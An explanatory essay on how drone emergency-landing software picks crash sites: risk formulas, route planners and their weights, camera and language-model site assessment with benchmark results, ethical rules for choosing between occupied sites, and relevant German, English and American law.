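Phone records also show only the share of people in each area, so the software would still need an estimate of the total number of people in the city to use them in the formula for expected deaths. The records are too coarse to separate a crowded playground from the empty car park beside it.

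### How much did the Maryland module reduce the risk?

The Maryland team tested its module in a simulated flight near the university, introducing a fault at six moments, once with a dead engine and once with a dead engine and stuck steering surfaces. If the drone could reach either end of its planned route, it went there. Otherwise the module looked for the least populated ground in the footprint and kept 30 metres away from crowded groups of buildings. Choosing a site took 0.01 to 0.04 seconds on a 2015 laptop.

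In the simulated crashes, the average number of deaths per 100,000 flight hours fell from 21.5 without the module to about 1.2 with it. Poissant and colleagues reported a 96% reduction, although the averages in their table give closer to 95%.

The simulations assumed no wind, no shelter and 2.17 failures per 100 flight hours, or one failure every 46 hours. That failure rate is very high, but it barely affects the percentage because it multiplies the deaths in both sets of runs. The same is true of an apparent error in the casualty area, which the paper gives as 77.75 square metres although its own dimensions give about 21. These assumptions do affect the absolute number of deaths, so 1.2 deaths per 100,000 hours is not a reliable forecast for real drones.

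The module reduced expected deaths by more than 99% when only the engine failed and the drone could still turn, and by about 88% when it could not turn either.

The reduction also depends on where the failure happens. In a 2020 follow-up, *Mitigation of Ground Impact Hazard for Safe Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operations*, Poissant, Castano and Xu reported a 97.5% reduction across 24 chosen combinations of fault and time of failure. They then ran 300 simulations in which the engine failed at random times, and reported an average reduction of only 42%. It was 16% over thinly populated areas, where most crash sites were already fairly safe, and 70% near crowded ones. The 42% is a simple average of the percentages for three groups of runs, whereas average deaths per 100,000 hours fell by about 60%, from 61 to 24. Either figure is a better guide to an ordinary flight than the results from hand-picked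 failures.

A more serious limitation is that the team invented the population data. LandScan's most detailed version, with 30-metre squares, is reserved for government agencies, so the team generated random values based on average densities around the university and added blocks of higher population to represent clusters of buildings. The module used this map to choose a crash site, and the team used it to count the deaths. The simulations therefore measured how well the module avoided people on its map, and would have counted a crash in a crowded park as a success if the map had shown the park as empty.

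### Getting to the site

A drone that has already had one failure may have another on the way to the safest site, so that site is not always the best choice. Several route-planning programs therefore use a cost map, which divides the ground or the air into cells and assigns each a number for the danger of flying through it. They then search for the route and landing site with the lowest total. A common search method is A* (pronounced "A star"), which estimates the danger remaining on each partial route and explores the most promising routes first.

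Atkins divided an area of Manhattan three kilometres square into two-metre cubes. The planner's routes could not pass through buildings or areas where the census density exceeded one person within two metres of the drone. Finding a route took between 1.3 and 10.9 seconds. A quadcopter can hover during the search, but in the slowest case the glider over the festival would lose about a quarter of its 40 seconds.

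The Milan planner chose different landing sites as the city got busier. At 6 a.m. on a Friday, it sent a drone across the quiet centre to a large cleared building site. At 9 a.m., it sent the drone south to a farm field, which was a slightly worse place to land but meant flying over fewer people. A single number in the program controls this compromise. If it is low, the drone will fly a long way over people to reach the safest site, and if it is high, the drone will usually take the nearest one. Di Donato and Atkins set it at 50 to balance the two, and they suggested other values for other failures, such as a high one for a drone that is nearly out of energy.

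Castagno, Ochoa and Atkins, in *Comprehensive Risk-based Planning for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Rooftop Landing* (2018), added flat roofs to the list of possible sites, since parks and fields are scarce in a city. They also plotted the risk of each landing site against the risk of getting there. The software can discard any option that is worse than another on both counts. To choose among the rest, somebody still has to decide how much extra risk along the route is acceptable for a safer landing.

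Software can do most of the searching before take-off. *Risk-aware Emergency Landing Planning for Gliding Aircraft Model in Urban Environments* (Sláma, Herynek and Faigl, 2023) uses the Turin formula to estimate the danger of landing sites for a Cessna 172, a small crewed aircraft, if its engine fails over a city. The program covers the airspace with a grid of positions, heights and headings. Starting with the lowest layer, it records the least dangerous site within gliding distance of each point. It then moves up one layer at a time, assigning each point the least dangerous site recorded for any lower point the aircraft could glide to from there.

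After an engine failure, the software only has to find a nearby grid point and follow the stored route down. Flight planners can also use the map to see in advance where an engine failure would leave no good options. The same method could suit a fixed-wing drone, which has even less time to search. However, the stored routes are only as current as the population estimates used to calculate them, so they do not account for a crowd that gathers after the calculation.

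### What the weights decide

Besides expected deaths, many planners score damage to property and to the aircraft, and they combine the scores using weights. The weights determine how much danger to people the software will allow in order to avoid a given amount of damage. They are value judgements, like those in the penalties Goodall discussed for cars.

In their Milan example, Di Donato and Atkins rated the danger to people, to property and to the drone as low (0), medium (0.5) or high (1). They added a fourth score for the size of the landing area and weighted all four equally. A sports ground outside working hours scored high for people and low for property and the drone. Open water scored high for the drone and low for the rest. If the two areas are equally large, they get the same total, so the program would rank landing among people playing football no worse than ditching in a lake.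 They used these numbers as an illustration and called for a careful discussion with stakeholders about acceptable levels of risk.

Atkins ranked people first, property second and the drone third, but the Manhattan planner penalised water more heavily than land in order to save the drone. Some weightings could therefore steer the drone away from an empty river and towards ground where a few people might be.

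A patent assigned to the company Near Earth Autonomy and Carnegie Mellon University gives people more weight. In Strabala, Scherer and Arcot (2020), in *Contingency Landing Site Map Generation System*, the software first combines the scores for property and aircraft and then adds the score for people. With the example weights, the two steps reduce to:

site score = (8 × people + 3 × property + 1 × aircraft) ÷ 12

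Each score runs from 0 to 1, and a lower total is better. A site with nobody on it but the worst scores for property and aircraft gets a total of 4/12. A site with a people score of 0.5 and no risk to property or the aircraft gets the same total. If the second site's people score were any lower, the software would choose it and put people at risk to spare a building and the aircraft. The people score represents the likelihood that somebody is there, not the number of people who might die, so two walkers who are certain to be in a field could count as much as a crowd of 200.

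Even a planner that accounts for the number of people at a site can become almost insensitive to it in crowded places. Castagno and colleagues converted population density into a penalty between 0 and 1, using a curve that gives 0.5 at average density. Between four and eight times the average density, expected deaths would double, but the penalty rises only from about 0.94 to about 0.996. If every site within reach is crowded, small differences in terrain or property could outweigh a large difference in the number of people.

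The same paper assigns costs to types of ground. Flat roofs get 0 and parks get 0.5, but both have the same property cost. If a roof and a park have the same size and census density, the planner will choose the roof. That would probably be right for the crowded park in the worked example, but the planner would have no information about the crowd, and it would also choose the roof on a wet morning when the park was empty.

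## Can a drone tell who is below it?

In a trolley case, we are told who is on each track, but a drone's software has to identify who is below while the aircraft is coming down. Population maps give only averages, so the software usually relies on a single downward-facing camera.

### Turning a picture into a risk map

Much landing software uses image segmentation, which assigns every pixel in a picture to a category such as grass, pavement, car or person. A neural network trained on hand-labelled images does this. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (De la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues, 2025) describes using such a network to land a simulated drone in crowded city scenes.

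Their software turns each label into a risk value from 0 to 4. Grass gets 0, other vegetation gets 1, and vehicles and pedestrians get 4. The software then combines each new risk map with the earlier ones and keeps the highest value recorded at each spot, so a stretch of road where it detected a car stays at 4 after the car has driven on. This also helps when the network misses a pedestrian in one frame but detects them in another. But the software only starts recording these values when the emergency begins, so a busy road that happens to be empty for those few seconds still counts as clear.

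Next, the software spreads the high values outwards to leave a margin around each hazard, and picks the point with the lowest score:

score = α × risk + β × distance from the centre of the image

The weights α and β determine how far the drone will go to find safer ground. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.01 per pixel. A pedestrian directly below scores 4, while a patch of grass 450 pixels away scores 4.5, so the software would choose the pedestrian. If β were small enough, it would choose the grass. The drone then descends only while the chosen point stays steady from frame to frame.

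De la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues tested this on recorded drone footage of four real places, with 100 random starting positions in each. On moving video, 90% to 100% of the landings were clear of hazards, compared with 45% to 66% when the landing point was random. The same network was used to guide the drone and to score the landings, so a pedestrian it failed to detect during the flight could also have been missed in the scoring. The team labelled the hazards in one video by hand, and the success rate was 98% with either the hand labels or the network's.

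Even in the busiest scene, nearly half of the random landings were on clear ground, so the software's task was to find a gap. The risk map suits that task, but it doesn't count people. It assigns a 4 to a pedestrian, a parked car, and every pixel of a crowd.

Labelling also gets harder with height. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes aerial images in which a person is only a few pixels across, and reports that two standard detectors performed 30% and 50% worse on aerial images than on ground-level ones. In *SynDrone* (2023), a set of computer-generated city images, a network trained on views from a height of 20 metres scored only 28.1% on views from 80 metres. Training on three heights together gave 61.1% across all three.

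A detector can also miss a hazard that isn't on its list of things to search for. Ghazanfari and Wei (2026), in *See&Say*, filmed three suburban scenes to test software that finds a safe place for a delivery drone to drop a package. Detectors limited to ten categories, such as people, cars and bicycles, found only about 8% of the area that a human annotator had marked as unsafe. Adding a check for uneven ground raised this to 63%. The team then added a language model, an AI system trained on text and images, which was given images of each scene and suggested further hazards for the detector to search for. This raised the figure to 87%.

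### Adding map data

Some dangers are not in the picture at all. A school playground may look flat and empty in a satellite photograph, but it is a bad place to land at ten on a weekday morning. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing*, built a system to catch such cases, which they first published in February 2026. It works in three stages:

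1. A segmentation network labels an aerial or satellite image and discards unsuitable ground such as water and buildings. The software compares the labels with an ordinary map, because the network sometimes mistook dense forest for bare soil. It then looks for the centres of large open areas.
2. The software cuts out a small picture of each candidate site and asks a language model whether the ground is flat, open and free of hazards such as vehicles. If the model rejects a site, the software lowers that spot's score but can still try places nearby.
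3. A language model receives the pictures that passed, along with nearby places such as schools and petrol stations, the time, the weather, any public events, and safety rules based on SORA. It ranks the sites and gives a reason for each.

Hua and colleagues tested five language models in the second stage, using aerial photographs of Potsdam, Germany, and satellite images of Nanjing, China. Human annotators had judged 57% of the Potsdam candidates and 63% of the Nanjing candidates suitable. In the table, precision is the share of a model's accepted sites that were suitable, and recall is the share of suitable sites that the model accepted.

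| Model | Potsdam precision | Potsdam recall | Nanjing precision | Nanjing recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 83.0% | 77.2% | 86.3% | 69.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 75.5% | 70.2% | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 57.9% | 92.2% | 74.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 86.0% | 64.9% | 88.6% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.7% | 50.9% | 83.3% | 63.5% |

Low precision is the more dangerous fault because it means the model approves bad sites. On the Potsdam images, one in four of the sites GPT-5.4 accepted was unsuitable, compared with about one in thirty for Claude. Claude also rejected almost half of the good sites. That hardly matters when a drone has dozens of sites in reach, since it needs only one, but it could matter a great deal when it has three. These scores describe the models of early 2026. Newer models now exist, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, both cited in *Drone-PUR*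 (2026), a test of reasoning about drone footage.

For the third stage, the team wrote 100 queries for each city. Each query offered four sites, and annotators had marked the best and the worst. Doubao had to class every site as suitable, unsuitable or "other". It called the best site suitable and the worst unsuitable in 68% of the Potsdam queries and 67% of the Nanjing ones. It made a clear error, calling the best site unsuitable or the worst suitable, in 11% and 8% respectively. Without the map data, the correct rates fell to 40% and 44%, and the clear error rates rose to 28% and 27%.

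Map data therefore helped a lot, but the error rate combines rejecting the best site, which wastes an option, with approving the worst, which could bring the drone down on people. Hua and colleagues say that most errors came from subtle details, such as a note that a square was empty at 5 a.m. They report an error rate of 5% after leaving out 80 such cases, but those cases make up 40% of the test. They also involve information a failing drone needs, such as whether a square is empty at the moment. An archived satellite image cannot show that, so the model has to infer it from the time and the type of place.

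### GPT-5 over a simulated city

In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) gave language models a live camera view from a drone flying over a detailed simulated city with moving cars and pedestrians. In an emergency, ordinary software cropped out as many as five flat areas from the camera image, and the language model ranked them. The drone then flew above the top choice and took a close-up. If the model confirmed that the site was safe, the drone descended part of the way and repeated the process; if not, the search began again. The second check guards against people and cars moving onto the site while the drone is on its way.

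The team first used two prepared scenes, each with one clear roof and one cluttered roof, and ran 20 trials of each step: choosing a roof and confirming the choice. GPT-5 chose and confirmed the clear roof every time. The smaller GPT-5 mini also always chose it, but confirmed it in 95% of trials in one scene and 75% in the other. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three, chose the clear roof in 20% of trials in the first scene. In the second scene it always chose correctly but confirmed its choice only 20% of the time, often because it mistook ordinary roof tiles for an uneven surface.

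The open city was harder, even for GPT-5. It landed the drone safely from 15 of 20 starting points. Of the other five runs, two ended on roofs full of ventilation equipment and two on highways. In the fifth, the drone spent several rounds over a busy highway before it reached a clear roof. GPT-5 then did not confirm the landing because it wrongly detected two birds on the roof. The drone had used up its ten rounds, so the program forced it to land.

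All 15 safe landings were on open roofs, and a camera cannot show who is under a roof. This is a minor problem if the drone lands gently under power, but a serious one if it hits the roof at speed.

### Does the answer come in time?

GPT-5 took an average of 25.8 seconds to answer a query. GPT-5 mini took 15.2 seconds, and GPT-5 nano, which was less accurate than mini, took 16.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took 3.8 seconds and landed the drone safely in at least 80% of the complete runs in the prepared scenes.

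A multirotor that has lost all power could not use any answer, because it cannot steer and has only a few seconds before it hits the ground. One GPT-5 query would take nearly two-thirds of the 40 seconds available to the glider above the street festival, and a ranking query followed by a confirmation query would take about 52 seconds. Two Gemini queries would take about 7.5 seconds, but a glider cannot hover over a site while it waits for the second answer.

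The method therefore suits a multirotor whose motors still work, such as one with a low battery. Even then, safe landings in the open city took 2.2 rounds on average, and at two GPT-5 queries a round that means nearly two minutes of waiting. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 36 metres during a single 25.8-second query, far enough to reach the middle of a site that was empty when the camera took the picture.

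Newer models may well be faster, but the largest ones run in data centres, and a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use them. A small segmentation network can run on board, so it doesn't need the link. In the main test by de la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues, complete landings simulated on moving video took about 15 to 17 seconds, although the software ran on a desktop computer.

*Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning* (Qian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model drafts safety rules before take-off and experts review them. In flight, a small network labels the image and a separate program applies the rules. The system found a safe landing place in 61 of 72 simulated scenes, and the team showed that it could run on a computer small enough for a drone.

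### What if no site is safe?

None of these tests deliberately gave the software a choice among sites that were all dangerous. The crowded city footage showed enough free ground for many random landings to succeed, and the prepared scenes used with GPT-5 always had a clear roof. Hua and colleagues' scoring doesn't allow for such a case, because a model that correctly called all four dangerous sites unsuitable would get a clear error for rejecting the "best" one.

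In one of GPT-5's runs in the open city, the drone started over an area with few places to land, and the model kept choosing a highway. It called off the landing twice because a vehicle had appeared. In the fifth round it chose the highway again even though a vehicle was on it, because it classed the alternative, a car park, as too cluttered. The road happened to clear before the drone arrived.

GPT-5's instructions required a site free of people and obstructions, but did not specify which condition mattered more when no site met both. They also required the model to pick the lowest-risk site and never refuse. The model favored the highway, which avoided obstacles but endangered drivers. A person who had thought about the question beforehand might have preferred the other site.

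Fixed rules can have a similar gap. One of Qian and colleagues' rules marks a paved area as hazardous if it contains a person, a dog, a bicycle or a car. This works well when another area is empty. But if one area contains two walkers and another contains 200 people watching a parade, the rule marks both as hazardous and gives no basis for choosing the area with fewer people.

The published success rates measure how well landing software finds empty ground. They do not show how it would choose between occupied sites, and a system that lands safely 98% of the time could still choose badly in the other 2%. Engineers could test this in a simulator by putting different numbers of people on every site within reach, calculating the expected deaths for each, and seeing which site the software picks.

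### How many people, and who are they?

To do well in such a test, the software would have to count people, or at least estimate how densely they are packed. In *CrowdCue* (2026), a language model trained for counting was wrong by an average of 9 people in images of up to 50. An error of that size could easily hide the difference between one person and five, which the trolley problem depends on. In images of more than 1,000 people, the average error was about 449, and the model consistently counted too few. This larger error may matter less in practice, because a site with 600 people still looks far more dangerous than one with six.

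Unfamiliar aerial footage adds to the error. In *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale*, AllGhayth, AlOtaibi and AlSubaie (2026) trained a crowd-counting model that was off by about 15 people on average in validation. On new aerial footage, the average error grew by 48. Adapting the model to the new footage reduced its tendency to undercount dense crowds and did not require labeling the new images.

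In some trolley puzzles, the choice is between sparing a child or an adult, or a doctor or a thief. Software can estimate a few such traits, but not reliably. The program in *Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (2026) put pedestrians in the right age group in only 54.81% of cropped images. Mbongo, Hambarde and Proença (2025), in *When Gender is Hard to See*, trained a network to recognise gender in drone images. In images taken from directly overhead, it correctly identified about 95% of the women from up to 20 metres and 70% from above 80 metres.

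Recognising a particular individual is harder still. In *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026), software that matched people across drone and ground-level views succeeded 36% of the time with the drone at 10 metres, and 15.9% at 15 metres. The 15 traits labelled in Mbongo and colleagues' images include age, ethnicity and footwear, but not occupation. A uniform might give a clue, but most people's clothes do not reveal their job.

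Better cameras and newer models will probably improve these figures, so the case against such guesses should not rest on accuracy alone. Even where no rule forbids sorting people by personal features, a company would have to build the classifier long before any emergency, and could then use it on everyone its drones flew over. Mbongo and colleagues mention demographic analytics as a use for recognising gender from a distance. The operator also owes the thief and the doctor the same duty not to injure them.

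Age can affect who gets hurt even if the software never estimates it. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars and found that the miss rate was on average 20.14% higher for children than for adults. The missed pedestrians tended to be small in the image. The study did not cover drones, but children also look smaller than adults from the air. A landing program with the same weakness could undercount the people in a playground and send the drone there. To check for this weakness, engineers need test images labeled by age, but the drone does not need to guess anyone's age in flight.

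## By what rule should a drone choose between crash sites?

Even with perfect cameras, a drone would need a rule for choosing between two occupied sites. Suppose a heavy drone loses its motor and can glide to only two sites. At site A, five people are sitting at a picnic table, and the drone has a 10% chance of hitting the table and killing all five. At site B, one person is digging in a narrow garden, and the drone has a 40% chance of killing that person. Assume that these figures are correct and that the software has them in time, although no current system can provide this. Several rules seem reasonable, but they lead to different choices.

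### Counting deaths or counting accidents

The simplest rule is to minimise expected deaths. Expected deaths are 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 at site A and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 at site B, so under this rule the drone should choose B. Over 100 such failures, always choosing A would cause about 50 deaths in 10 accidents, and always choosing B about 40 deaths in 40 accidents. The argument for B is that about ten more people live, and that a death matters just as much when the victim dies alone as when four others die too.

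But saving those ten lives exposes the gardener to a 40% chance of death, while nobody at the table would face more than 10%. The rule adds up risks to different people as if they all fell on one person, who could sensibly accept a loss in one place for a larger gain in another. Foot's advice to do the least injury possible does not settle the choice, because she was comparing certain deaths. When the deaths are uncertain, crashing at either site could count as the lesser injury.

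Small errors can also change the result. With four people at the table, the sites tie at 0.4, but with three, the drone should go to A. The counts in *CrowdCue* were off by more than one person, so real software would sometimes choose a site because of a miscount.

An operator could instead minimise the chance that anyone dies. This favours A, where nobody would die nine times out of ten, compared with six times out of ten at B. However, under this rule, it makes no difference how many people die beyond the first. An operator following it would accept a 10% chance of killing 200 people to avoid an 11% chance of killing one.

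Someone who feared a mass-casualty accident above all might compare the worst outcomes, five deaths at A and one at B, and choose B. This rule ignores probability, so a drone following it would kill one person for certain to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of killing two.

Much of this disagreement disappears for small drones. If a drone can kill at most one person, its expected deaths equal its chance of killing anyone, so the two rules always pick the same site. They can pick different sites for heavy aircraft, or when a drone might hit a bus or start a fire.

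### The person most at risk

Another rule is to minimise the risk to whoever is in the most danger. The highest individual risk is 10% at A and 40% at B, so the drone should go to A. The reasoning is that people can object only on their own behalf. The gardener has a stronger objection to a 40% risk than anyone at the table has to a 10% risk, and the five weaker objections can't be added together because no single person has the combined objection.

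This rule is a serious answer to the one that counts deaths, but it can send the drone to the site where far more people are expected to die. If a thousand people at one site each faced a 10% risk of death, and one person at another faced an 11% risk, this rule would send the drone towards the thousand, with 100 expected deaths instead of 0.11. Few people would accept this, so the rule is more plausible as a limit on how much risk one person should bear than as a complete way of choosing.

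### Drawing lots

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek argued that five deaths are not worse than one simply because there are more of them. If he had a drug that could save either one stranger or five others, he would toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance of survival. A drone's software could do the same with a random number.

A coin toss between A and B would not give everyone equal chances, because each person at the table would face a 5% risk and the gardener would face 20%. If the software instead chooses A with probability p, each person at the table faces a risk of 0.1p and the gardener faces 0.4(1 − p). These risks are equal when p is 0.8, and all six people then face a risk of 8%.

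| Rule | Site | Deaths in 100 failures | Fatal accidents in 100 failures | Greatest risk to one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | B | 40 | 40 | 40% |
| Lowest chance that anyone dies | A | 50 | 10 | 10% |
| Lowest risk for the person most at risk | A | 50 | 10 | 10% |
| Coin toss | A or B | 45 | 25 | 20% |
| Lottery with an 80% chance of A | A or B | 48 | 16 | 8% |

The weighted lottery is better for the person most at risk than always choosing A, so anyone who holds that rule has a reason to prefer the lottery. But it leads to about eight more deaths than always choosing B. It may also be hard to defend to a bereaved family, who would learn that there was a reason to avoid hitting their relative but the software chose the crash site by lottery.

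### Who was already in danger, and who gains from the flight?

The remaining two rules need facts that the percentages leave out.

One rule forbids steering towards people who were not already in danger. If the drone was heading for the table when its motor failed, it must not turn towards the garden, and vice versa. The rule's advantage is that nobody has to fear that a machine will steer into them to save somebody else. It also matches Thomson's later view that a bystander may not turn the trolley onto a stranger.

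The operator of a failing drone is not a bystander, however, and it is hard to say who is already in danger. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, raise this problem for cars. A pedestrian on the pavement might count as involved from the start, or only after the decision to swerve. Robinson and colleagues also point out that braking in a straight line is itself a policy, which someone has to justify if the car hits a child when it could have hit a wall.

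The problem is worse for a drone because it has no lane to stay in. It may be heading toward the table only because it was halfway through a turn, and a second later it would have been heading toward the garden. Everyone within gliding distance could be hit. Applied strictly, the rule would even forbid Foot's pilot from steering away from a crowded district toward a quieter one.

The other rule gives priority to people who gain nothing from the flight. If the five at the table are waiting for the lunch the drone is carrying, and the gardener has ordered nothing, the drone should go to A. It seems fair that those who benefit should also bear the risks. The principle works well for the operator, who earns money from the flight and should give up the drone and its cargo before endangering anyone.

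The rule that those who benefit from a flight should bear its risks works badly for customers. Someone who orders a sandwich has not agreed to a 10% chance of death, and other people at the delivery address may not have ordered anything. When a drone carries medical samples, almost anyone might benefit one day. It is fairer to make beneficiaries pay through prices, insurance and compensation, which don't require software to aim a drone at them.

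### The German ruling on hijacked airliners

German law has dealt with a similar choice. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed and gave himself up. Two years later, in response to this and the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was about to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it.

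Six frequent flyers challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. One reason was that the constitution did not then allow the armed forces to use military weapons in disaster relief. The other was that the state may not kill innocent passengers and crew to save people on the ground. The court held that doing so treats the passengers and crew as objects and denies them the value that every human being has.

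The judges then rejected the main arguments for shooting:

- Passengers do not consent to this by boarding an aeroplane. The court called that idea "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- It makes no difference that the passengers may be about to die anyway, because a short life has the same protection as a long one. Nobody on the ground could usually be sure of their fate either.
- Passengers do not become part of the weapon because a hijacker has seized the aircraft.
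- The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it can use only constitutional means to do so.

The court left open whether someone who gave such an order anyway would be guilty of a crime.

The court's description of the passengers as a "means" goes further than double effect would. The air force needs to stop the aircraft and would be glad if the passengers survived, so under the doctrine Foot describes, their deaths would be foreseen but not intended. The court apparently thought that a state can be using people as means even when their deaths contribute nothing to the rescue.

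A drone has no passengers to consider, and the judges considered it obvious that shooting down an unmanned aircraft does not violate anyone's dignity. But they also said that the state must protect anyone whom falling debris might kill, and that whoever orders a shot must take that danger into account. The court heard evidence that the air force should not shoot when debris is certain to harm people in a densely populated area.

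The court's ban was absolute for innocent people on board, but for people on the ground it asked decision-makers to weigh the danger case by case. The picnickers and the gardener are much more like the people under the debris than the people on board, because none of them is trapped or almost certain to die. The ruling therefore gives no clear reason to forbid a choice between A and B, although it would make a German legislature cautious about ordering software to kill a particular person. The ruling limits what the state may do and does not directly govern a private delivery company.

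The debris question has become more practical since then. After drone sightings over German infrastructure increased, the government proposed letting the armed forces use weapons, jammers and other means against drones. The explanation in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025) limits this to cases where someone appears about to use a drone against human life or a critical facility and nothing else will stop it. There must also be an impending disaster, such as an attack on a large crowd, and the response must be proportionate.

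The lower house approved the change on 26 February 2026 (Reuters, *Germany expands military powers to fight drones*, 2026), and the upper house let it through on 6 March (Stemmler, *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, 2026). Like Thomson's bystander, an officer who brings down a drone over a town partly chooses where a danger that someone else created will fall.

### What Germany decided about cars

In 1951, sixteen years before Foot's article, the German lawyer Hans Welzel described a runaway freight car that would crash into a passenger train. A railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel asked whether the official deserved punishment. A drone's programmer faces a different task, because the programmer has time to think and the decision will apply to many future accidents.

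The German transport ministry gave this problem to a panel of 14 experts led by a former Constitutional Court judge. The panel, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), published 20 rules. First, vehicles should drive in a way that keeps dilemmas from arising. If harm is unavoidable, software must accept damage to property or animals when this prevents injury to people.

The commission admitted that even this ranking has exceptions. Damage to a fuel tanker or a city's power grid could go on to hurt people. A drone that avoids a pavement but hits a power line could also hurt people.

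The commission thought that nobody could write a program that was beyond ethical question for cases where lives are at stake on both sides. It noted that under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be to blame. A court can excuse a decision made in an emergency, but it is much harder to turn that excuse into an instruction for a machine, because the programmer is not in an emergency.

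Rule 9 has four parts:

- Software must not distinguish between possible victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- It must not offset one victim against another.
- General programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who help to create the risks of travel must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

The ban on using personal features is clear, but it does not help the drone choose between A and B, because the software has no such information. The next two parts seem to conflict, because going to B reduces the expected number of deaths but also appears to offset the gardener against the five people at the table.

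The commission called the killing of a person by an automated vehicle wrong "without exception" and refused to let software sacrifice one person to save several. But it added that when several people are already in immediate danger, it might be reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest. Its members could not agree on this point and asked for more research. If everyone within gliding distance of a failing drone counts as already in danger, the choice of crash site falls under this unresolved case.

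The commission was clearer about manufacturers. If a faulty airbag kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the maker is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to make the airbag safe. The commission applied the same principle to collision-avoidance software. For a drone company, that would shift attention from the crash to the years of design and testing before it.

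Parliament took up only part of rule 9. The government's bill for the 2021 act on autonomous driving, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires an accident-avoidance system that:

- aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- puts human life first when different kinds of harm are unavoidable;
- gives no extra weight to personal characteristics when every option endangers someone's life.

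The bill neither bans offsetting one life against another nor requires saving the greater number. The government explained that it preferred general principles because a list of rules for particular dilemmas would always have gaps.

In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022), Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (a former member of the commission) criticise the act for not defining personal characteristics, which leaves it unclear whether software may treat a pedestrian who crosses illegally differently from one who obeys the law. Given the commission's views and the court's rulings, they think it plausible that the act rules out offsetting lives, but they want lawmakers to say so instead of leaving manufacturers to guess.

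The act applies to motor vehicles on public roads, and the commission's rules are only recommendations about cars, so neither binds drone operators. Still, a drone regulator could adopt the ban on weighing personal features and the priority of people over property almost unchanged, and neither would require better sensors. The regulator would have to write a new rule for the choice between A and B.

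### Necessity in English and American law

The defence of necessity sometimes excuses people who break the criminal law to prevent something worse, but English courts have been very reluctant to apply it to killing. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive. The judges found them guilty of murder and asked how anyone could measure the comparative value of lives. The Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison.

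In 2000, the English Court of Appeal allowed doctors to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the operation would kill the weaker twin. Without it, both would probably have died within months. Lord Justice Brooke accepted a defence of necessity with three conditions: the act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must go no further than is reasonably necessary, and the harm it does must not be disproportionate to the harm it avoids. The weaker twin's short life expectancy counted in favour of the operation, whereas the German court refused to give the passengers' short life expectancy any weight. The English judges kept their decision narrow, and it did not create a general right to kill one person to save others.

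Neither case is likely to decide what happens after a drone crash. Murder in English law requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury. A jury may find that intention when the defendant knew that death or serious injury was virtually certain, but the gardener's risk is only 40%. A prosecutor would be more likely to consider manslaughter by gross negligence, or the aviation offence of negligently endangering people, and the main issue would be how careful the operator had been. Choosing the safer site would help to show care, so the operator might never need to plead necessity. The court would still have to decide what "safer" means when the measures favour different sites.

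American law varies by state. Many states have drawn on the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The code permits an otherwise criminal act if the person believes it necessary to avoid a greater harm, and according to the institute's commentary, saving more lives can justify taking fewer. Some states are stricter. In Wisconsin, necessity can only reduce the most serious form of intentional homicide to a lesser one.

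Under the Model Penal Code, people who recklessly or negligently caused an emergency cannot use the necessity defence against a charge that requires only recklessness or negligence. An operator who ignored a worn motor could not escape a charge of negligent homicide by showing that the software chose the better of two bad crash sites. The defence would be more useful to a police officer who diverted a stranger's failing drone away from a crowd.

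An older American case also bears on two of the rules above. In 1841 the crew of the *William Brown*, which had hit an iceberg, threw more than a dozen passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. At the trial of one sailor, Alexander Holmes, the judge told the jury that sailors who weren't needed to run the boat had no right to save themselves at the passengers' expense, and that people in an equal position should draw lots. The jury convicted Holmes of manslaughter. The judge combined a lottery with priority for the people the crew had a duty to protect. The drone operator's duty to sacrifice its own aircraft first has a similar basis.

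### Choosing before anyone knows who will be below

A company or regulator usually sets the rule for a whole fleet, long before any particular drone fails. This changes the comparison between A and B.

Imagine that the six people know that the drone will fail, but not which of them will be in the garden. Each has a five-in-six chance of being at the table and a one-in-six chance of being the gardener. Their risks of death are:

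always choose A: 5/6 × 10% = 8.3%

always choose B: 1/6 × 40% = 6.7%

All six, including the one who will turn out to be the gardener, are safer if the drone always goes to B. So the rule that protects the person most at risk now favours B as well. It favoured A only when applied after the six had taken their places. The lottery, which gives everyone a risk of 8%, also loses much of its appeal, because chance has already given each person the same prospect of ending up in the garden.

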